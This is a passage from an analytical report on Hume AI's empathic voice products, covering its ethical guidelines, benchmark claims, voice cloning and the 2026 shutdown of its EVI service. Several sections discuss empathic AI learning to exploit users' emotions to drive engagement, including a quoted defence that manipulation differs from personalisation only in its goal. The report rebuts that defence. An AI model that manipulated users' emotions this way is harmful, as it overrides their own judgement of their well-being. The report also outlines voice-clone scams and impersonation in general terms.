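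Cowen's main answer to the fear of manipulation is the Hume Initiative. Its *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* set out six principles: beneficence, emotional primacy, scientific legitimacy, inclusivity, transparency and consent. Emotional primacy is the most relevant here. The Initiative's *Guiding Principles* warn that an AI which uses people's emotional behaviour to increase purchases, engagement or habit formation "can learn to exploit and manipulate our emotions". This is also Bland's worry. As the Guardian reported, the Initiative's list of unsupported uses covers manipulation and deception, with "optimising for user engagement" among its examples.

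The guidelines are also stricter about evidence than Hume's marketing was. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* puts user satisfaction in the lowest of three tiers of measures, noting that people can be satisfied with tobacco. It advises developers to measure emotions days or weeks after use where possible, and to run randomised tests of an algorithm's effects on well-being before deploying it. For the largest high-risk applications, it recommends tracking at least four measures among 10,000 or more users every day and publishing the anonymised results. In his EVI 2 post, Cowen promises a model that can optimise for "users' happiness and satisfaction", but he reports no such test.

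Cowen's statements about engagement have varied. In 2022 he told thoughtbot that engagement was "not necessarily a bad proxy" for what people want to spend time on, though not a good one in all cases. He told Tom's Guide that Hume was building systems to adapt accent and personality to the user, "whatever works to help you engage with the AI". He may only have meant making people comfortable, but software has to infer comfort from behaviour, and one obvious sign is that the user keeps talking.

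On TWiT, the journalist Paris Martineau asked Cowen how reading people's emotions to satisfy them differed from manipulation. Cowen replied that he saw no difference between manipulation and personalisation "other than what the end goal is", and that nobody would accuse a person of manipulating them out of a wish to make them happy. But people do make that accusation. If a mother hides a letter offering her son a job abroad because she is sure he'd be miserable there, she has manipulated him even if she is right. He objects to her taking the decision away from him. The Initiative's principle of consent fits this case better than Cowen's reply, since it treats the people affected as the best judges of whether a technology serves their well-being.

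Cowen also argued that the EU's AI Act makes manipulation harder to detect. He said a company could train an AI on people's expressions, but the restrictions on labelling those expressions would stop anyone from studying whether the AI was exploiting them. He has a point about the burden on researchers, but he overstated it, because the outright ban covers only workplaces and education, and the Act separately forbids AI that manipulates behaviour.

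Hume, rather than the Initiative, enforces the Initiative's rules, through its contracts with customers. In 2022 Cowen ran both organisations, and he told thoughtbot that the company was the nonprofit's sole supporter. He argued that the arrangement was good for business as well as ethical, because customers would trust a firm that could be held to its commitments. Tietz-Sokolskaya was less sure that the arrangement would survive pressure from investors, and asked how a growing company could keep checking every user.

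The contractual basis for the Initiative's guidelines is weaker than Cowen's descriptions suggest. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines*, part of its developer documentation, require all commercial applications to follow them. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans impersonation without permission and encouragement of self-harm, among other things, and requires customers to disclose when people are dealing with an AI. Neither that policy nor the *Terms of Service* (2026), which date from after Cowen's departure, mentions the Initiative or engagement. However, the terms incorporate any guidelines that Hume posts or links to for the service, so the Initiative's guidelines may still bind customers. Hume can also close an account at any time for any reason, which lets it enforce the guidelines but does not require it to.

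Cowen told the Guardian that developers could deploy only supported uses, and a Hume product manager told Tietz-Sokolskaya that the company vetted every application. Neither named a customer that Hume had turned away or cut off, or said how many, if any, there were. Hume may have refused some quietly. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because the 2026 terms forbid customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about the service.

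## Octave, EVI 3 and the end of the voice products

Almost all the performance figures for Hume's later voice models come from Hume itself. The company launched the first of these models, a text-to-speech system called Octave, in February 2025. Older text-to-speech software makes little use of what a sentence means, so it reads a joke and a condolence in much the same voice. Hume built Octave on a language model and trained it to predict speech as well as text, so that a script's meaning could shape its delivery.

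A sample line in Hume AI's *Octave TTS* sarcastically welcomes yet another meeting about the colour of a logo. The line isn't labelled as sarcastic, but a model that has learned how people write and talk can infer the tone because the speaker goes on to ask who cares about functionality. Users could also type directions, telling Octave to whisper "Are you serious?" or say it furiously. Cowen told VentureBeat that the training data included tens of trillions of text tokens and millions of hours of public speech. Hume added webcam recordings of people reacting to videos, telling stories and talking to friends and family. These recordings were closer to everyday speech than the actors' recordings in the 2019 study, though Hume was now teaching a model to produce expression rather than judge it.

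At launch, Hume compared Octave with Voice Design, a rival product from ElevenLabs that also creates a voice from a written description. Hume wrote 120 descriptions, had Google's Gemini write dialogue for each, and generated three samples per description with each system. Then 180 people listened to pairs of samples without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred Octave for audio quality in 71.6 per cent of trials, for matching the description in 57.7 per cent, and for naturalness in 51.7 per cent.

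The naturalness result is close to an even split. By the usual 5 per cent standard, ruling out chance for a lead that small would take about 3,300 independent trials, or 18 to 19 from each rater. Hume says only that each rater completed "multiple trials". The result for audio quality is much stronger, but Hume's main claim was that a system which understands a script will read it more naturally, and this test gives that claim very little support. *Hume AI just unveiled Octave*, in Tom's Guide, described the study as internal and unreleased, so outsiders could not check the ratings.

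A larger study, also blind, followed in April. According to Hume AI's *How does Hume Octave compare to other leading TTS models like Elevenlabs?*, 1,200 participants wrote their own prompts and each rated at least five pairs of samples. Octave won 68 per cent of its matchups, ElevenLabs 60.9 per cent and a third system, Papla, 54.9 per cent. Each rate covers matchups against all the other systems, so Octave did not necessarily beat ElevenLabs 68 per cent of the time. This study is better evidence than the first because Hume did not choose the texts.

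### EVI 3 and its two kinds of token

Hume announced EVI 3 on 29 May 2025. In *Introducing EVI 3*, Cowen describes a single model that works with text tokens and voice tokens together. A developer can put both in the prompt, for example using text to instruct EVI 3 to act as an impatient museum guide and voice tokens to give it a manner of speaking to continue. Users could talk to any of the more than 100,000 voices that Octave's customers had already designed.

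EVI 3 could also take in new information in the middle of a reply. If someone asked whether a pharmacy was open, it could begin a sentence about Sunday hours while a search ran, then finish the sentence with the answer. Developers could still use a larger model from another company. Hume AI's *Announcing EVI 3 API* explains that, in this case, EVI 3 began each response and the outside model took over as soon as it could. The first EVI had divided the work in much the same way.

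Hume then used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for better outputs, to train EVI 3 to "identify and hone the preferred qualities of any human voice". Contrary Research, an investor's research service, calls this technique "reinforcement learning from human expression", which suggests rewards for smiles and laughs, as Cowen had proposed in 2024. But "preferred qualities" sounds more like people rating voices. Hume also credits "multimodal reward modeling" in its API announcement, which usually means training one model to predict such ratings and using it to reward another. If so, EVI 3 learned its manner of speaking from much the same kind of feedback that other companies use to train chatbots, applied to sound.

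### What Hume's tests of EVI 3 measured

Hume's broadest test compared EVI 3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants talked to each system for one to three minutes, trying to get it to say something interesting, without knowing which was which. They then rated amusement, audio quality, empathy, expressiveness, handling of interruptions, naturalness and response speed. EVI 3 scored higher on all seven. The test shows that people enjoyed a short chat with EVI 3 more, but it was too short to show whether they would keep enjoying it or become attached to it.

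In the second test, participants asked each system to speak in about 30 emotions and styles, such as sad, sultry, out of breath and like a pirate, and rated each attempt from 1 to 5. EVI 3 beat GPT-4o, Gemini and a system from the start-up Sesame. Only the comparison with GPT-4o was blind, because Hume sent participants to Gemini's and Sesame's own apps. TestingCatalog reported 1,720 participants and described the tests as blind for all three rivals.

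The third test is the most relevant to whether EVI responds to the voice or just to the words, which reviewers could not settle in 2024. Participants acted one of nine emotions while asking a fixed question such as "Can you tell what emotion is in my voice?" Unlike Cowen's remark to Forbes about his dead dog, the wording did not indicate the emotion. Participants then rated how accurately each system had recognised the emotion, and EVI 3 scored higher than GPT-4o on eight of the nine.

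If the two systems had been equally good, EVI 3 would have won eight or more of the nine only about one time in fifty. So the advantage was probably real, but better recognition may not fully explain it. The participants who judged accuracy had just heard EVI 3 reply in a voice they found more natural, and people tend to give higher ratings to speakers they like.

Participants were also grading how well the system recognized their own acting. Hume defines its expression measures by what listeners hear, but the right answer in this test was what the speaker had meant to convey. If a participant tried to sound afraid but came across as excited, a system that answered "excited" would lose marks, even if every other listener also heard excitement. Hume could have separated what speakers intended from what listeners heard by playing the recordings to other people. The test supports a claim about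 deliberate signals from cooperative speakers, who are easier to read than a caller trying to hide his irritation.

Cowen also published response times, measured from Hume's New York office.

| System | Range (seconds) | Average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sesame | 0.8–1.2 | 1.0 |
| EVI 3 | 0.9–1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini Live | 1.2–3.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5–3.1 | 2.6 |

He wrote that EVI 3 was faster than other voice-to-voice models in initial testing, but Sesame was faster in his own figures. EVI 3's servers were on the opposite coast, which may have slowed it. The announcement also gave a figure of under 300 milliseconds, but this was for the model on the best available hardware, and a user in New York waited about four times as long.

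In April 2026, Hume let developers choose how long EVI waited in silence before treating the user's turn as over, according to Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026). The default was 800 milliseconds and the minimum was 500, which makes 300 milliseconds look even further from what users experienced. Hume may have combined this setting with the user's tone of voice, which was supposed to make such waits unnecessary.

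EVI 3 was warmly received. In Tom's Guide's *I test AI every day*, the site's AI editor called it the best AI voice generator he had ever used. That ranking is now out of date, and by November 2026 Hume was comparing its models with Gemini 4.

### How Hume came to sell voice cloning

Hume had ruled out voice cloning for EVI 2 in September 2024, but was demonstrating it by 23 December. Hume AI's *Introducing OCTAVE (Omni-Capable Text and Voice Engine)* (2024) presented an early version of Octave that could imitate a speaker from five seconds of audio. Hume had Octave continue a conference talk by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever in his voice, then reply to Cowen in the same voice. The company promised "a cautious approach" to release, beginning with trusted partners.

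At Octave's launch two months later, Cowen told VentureBeat that Hume restricted realistic children's voices and imitations of specific people, though it could adjust these limits for particular clients. Customers got voice cloning later in 2025, with the EVI 3 API. Hume said that 30 seconds of audio or less was enough to capture a speaker's timbre, accent and rhythm, and even "aspects of the speaker's personality". Half a minute of speech doesn't contain much personality, and Tom's Guide explained that the model used its large stock of other voices to fill the gaps, so part of each clone was a guess based on other people.

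Cowen told Tom's Guide that legitimate uses included dubbing, live translation and making content more accessible. He also argued that a bad actor would probably have a similar tool within six months. That is a reason to expect voice fraud whatever Hume did, but a weaker reason for Hume to offer the tool, since a cheap and polished service lets people clone voices even if they could not have built the software themselves. Cowen acknowledged the danger and said people should be wary of deepfakes on the phone.

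Most of the safeguards he described were meant to catch misuse after it had begun. Hume analysed every conversation, scored how likely it was to involve a scam or an unauthorised impersonation, and could cut off the customer. The words often reveal a scam, as when a caller claims to be a grandson and asks for money. Missing consent is much harder to detect, because a clone sounds the same whether or not the person agreed to it. Hume relied on its rules to prevent cloning without consent. Its policy of 15 July 2025 forbids customers to replicate a voice without "clear, affirmative consent".

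Cowen demonstrated the feature to Tom's Guide with the voices of Ricky Gervais and Audrey Hepburn. Hepburn died in 1993, and the article does not mention permission from Gervais or her estate. The policy applies to customers rather than Hume, and a joke on a video call harmed nobody. But if the chief executive uses celebrity voices to demonstrate a cloning tool, customers will probably clone celebrities too.

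Hume AI's *Octave 2*, from October 2025, increased the number of supported languages to 11 and halved the price. Hume made its Japanese and Korean samples by cloning native speakers' voices from 15-second recordings. It also previewed voice conversion, which replaces one speaker's voice with another's but keeps the timing and pronunciation, so a dubbed film could keep the original actor's voice.

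The same release included EVI 4-mini, the last version of the conversational product. It spoke all 11 languages. The documentation still listed only English for EVI 3, although Cowen had expected that version to become more proficient in four others. EVI 4-mini could not write its own replies, so developers had to connect an outside language model. Hume had returned to separate models for words and voice, the arrangement that EVI 2 and EVI 3 were supposed to improve on. Hume described this as temporary. A year later, Hume AI's *EVI Version* still listed only EVI 3 and EVI 4-mini as supported. Support for the first two versions had ended on 30 August 2025.

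### Cowen's departure and the turn to evaluation

On 22 January 2026, WIRED reported that Google DeepMind had signed a licensing agreement with Hume and was hiring Cowen and several of its top engineers. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, they were to help build voice and emotion technology into Google's main models. Andrew Ettinger, an investor and executive, became Hume's chief executive. John Beadle of AEGIS Ventures, one of Hume's investors, said Hume expected $100 million in revenue that year.

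eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) compared the deal with Google's $2.4 billion agreement with the coding start-up Windsurf and Microsoft's $650 million one with Inflection. In each case the large company took on founders and staff without buying the firm, which, eWeek noted, avoids the regulatory scrutiny of a takeover. Hume remained independent, but the person whose theory it had been built on now worked for a competitor.

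Under Ettinger, Hume began selling evaluations of other companies' voices. In the title of a February post listed by Plushcap, Ettinger complained that evaluation methods for voice AI "Haven't Caught Up". In July, Hume released a benchmark, which Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) presents as a measure of "the human quality of voice AI". Hume AI now describes its business as "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI".

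The benchmark concerned a weakness that the Guardian's hostile "I love you" had suggested in EVI two years earlier. Hume AI's *Model Architecture* reports that some systems that take in speech directly are still "largely transcript-driven", meaning that they respond to the words and make little use of the tone.

Hume's new testing methods were better than those it had used on its own products. For a ranking of voice cloning in September 2026, it had eleven models imitate the same 25 voices using the same seven texts. Three paid raters judged each clip without knowing which model had made it. Cartesia's model sounded the most natural, scoring 4.36 out of 5, but ranked only eighth for resembling the original speaker. A single "quality" rating, or a customer's general impression of a demo, could easily have hidden that difference.

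Hume rates companies it also wants as clients, which raises an obvious question about its independence. Google is also a licensee, and in September Hume announced that Google's newest text-to-speech model had topped its leaderboard. The following week, Hume published a case study of Google's multi-speaker speech to argue for private evaluations, which Hume sells. Buyers should know about the relationship, though none of this is evidence that the scores are biased.

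### Measuring expression without the conversation

The scoring that began as part of EVI became a product again in October 2026. Hume's Expression APIs score recorded or live speech on 414 labels for emotional expression and 190 for qualities such as raspy or monotone. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* suggests using them to label datasets, evaluate synthetic speech, and route or monitor live calls. The old prosody model had less than an eighth as many expression labels. A set this large needs very good evidence, but the evidence for its finer distinctions is modest. In Hume's internal test of those labels across 16 languages, its model did about as well as Google's general-purpose Gemini.

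On broader emotions, Hume's model ranked first of 11 systems across 32 public datasets. For example, the test took two recordings, one of which people had labelled sad, and checked whether the model gave that one the higher sadness score. This measures only ranking, so a model that scored every hostile "I love you" at 0.90 for love and every tender one at 0.95 would get full marks, although a developer who looked at the 0.90 would be badly misled. The training data includes more than 270 hours of recordings with emotion labels, but most of the speech is performed, which is a familiar limitation.

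Hume's Audio Decision API, which followed on 2 November, addresses the problem of misleading numbers more directly. A developer asks a question about a recording, such as "Does the customer sound frustrated?", and the model estimates how listeners would divide among the possible answers. In an internal test of 6,849 questions, the crowd agreed with the model 74 per cent of the time when it was 75 per cent confident. Its confidence was off by an average of 1 percentage point across that set, and by 4 to 11 points on four public datasets, which mostly concern the quality and naturalness of audio.

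Hume also reported that the model matched a human panel's average judgement 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for an individual rater. Individual raters' quirks cancel out in an average, so a model trained to predict averages can beat most individuals without detecting anything they miss. This is still a good result for a company that wants to replace listening panels.

Hume's intended customers include call centres, which could search their archives for every call in which a customer sounded frustrated. Callers would have no chance to correct a wrong label, which they might be able to do in a conversation with EVI.

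### The closure notice

Hume AI announced in *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* that access to both EVI and its text-to-speech API would end at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, and that it would permanently delete the data in customers' accounts after that date. It referred anyone looking for another supplier to its own rankings of voice models. The documentation for Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, listed the same date and "No replacement" for Hume's text-to-speech.

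The notice gives no reason. The title of Ettinger's April post, "The Value Is Moving Up the Stack", shows where his interest lay but doesn't explain the closure in November. The Hume release notes that Releasebot collected up to 17 November cover the new measurement products but do not mention the shutdown. On the day access was due to end, Hume published benchmark results for Audio Decision.

For most developers, losing a supplier means some weeks of work, but the loss may matter more where users had got to know a voice. Hume had promoted EverFriends.ai, which used EVI for eldercare, as an example of what empathic AI could do. If EverFriends was still using EVI in November, it had to replace its elderly users' companion or take it away. Critics of emotional dependence had worried mostly about products that keep people talking, but withdrawing a product can also harm people who have come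 to rely on it.

Hume has not announced an end to the Hume Initiative, and Contrary Research still described it in January 2026 as the ethical framework for all the company's research. The Initiative's principles require informed consent from the people an empathic technology affects, but Hume AI's terms of October 2026 make customers responsible for obtaining any consents they need for the recordings they upload. The terms also give Hume a perpetual licence to train its products on those recordings, which may include the voices of callers who have never heard of Hume.

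Hume did not give up voice cloning altogether, either. In March 2026 it released TADA, an open-source speech model whose public demo on Hugging Face clones a voice from a short audio prompt. When people run an open-source model on their own computers, Hume cannot score their conversations for signs of fraud or close their accounts.
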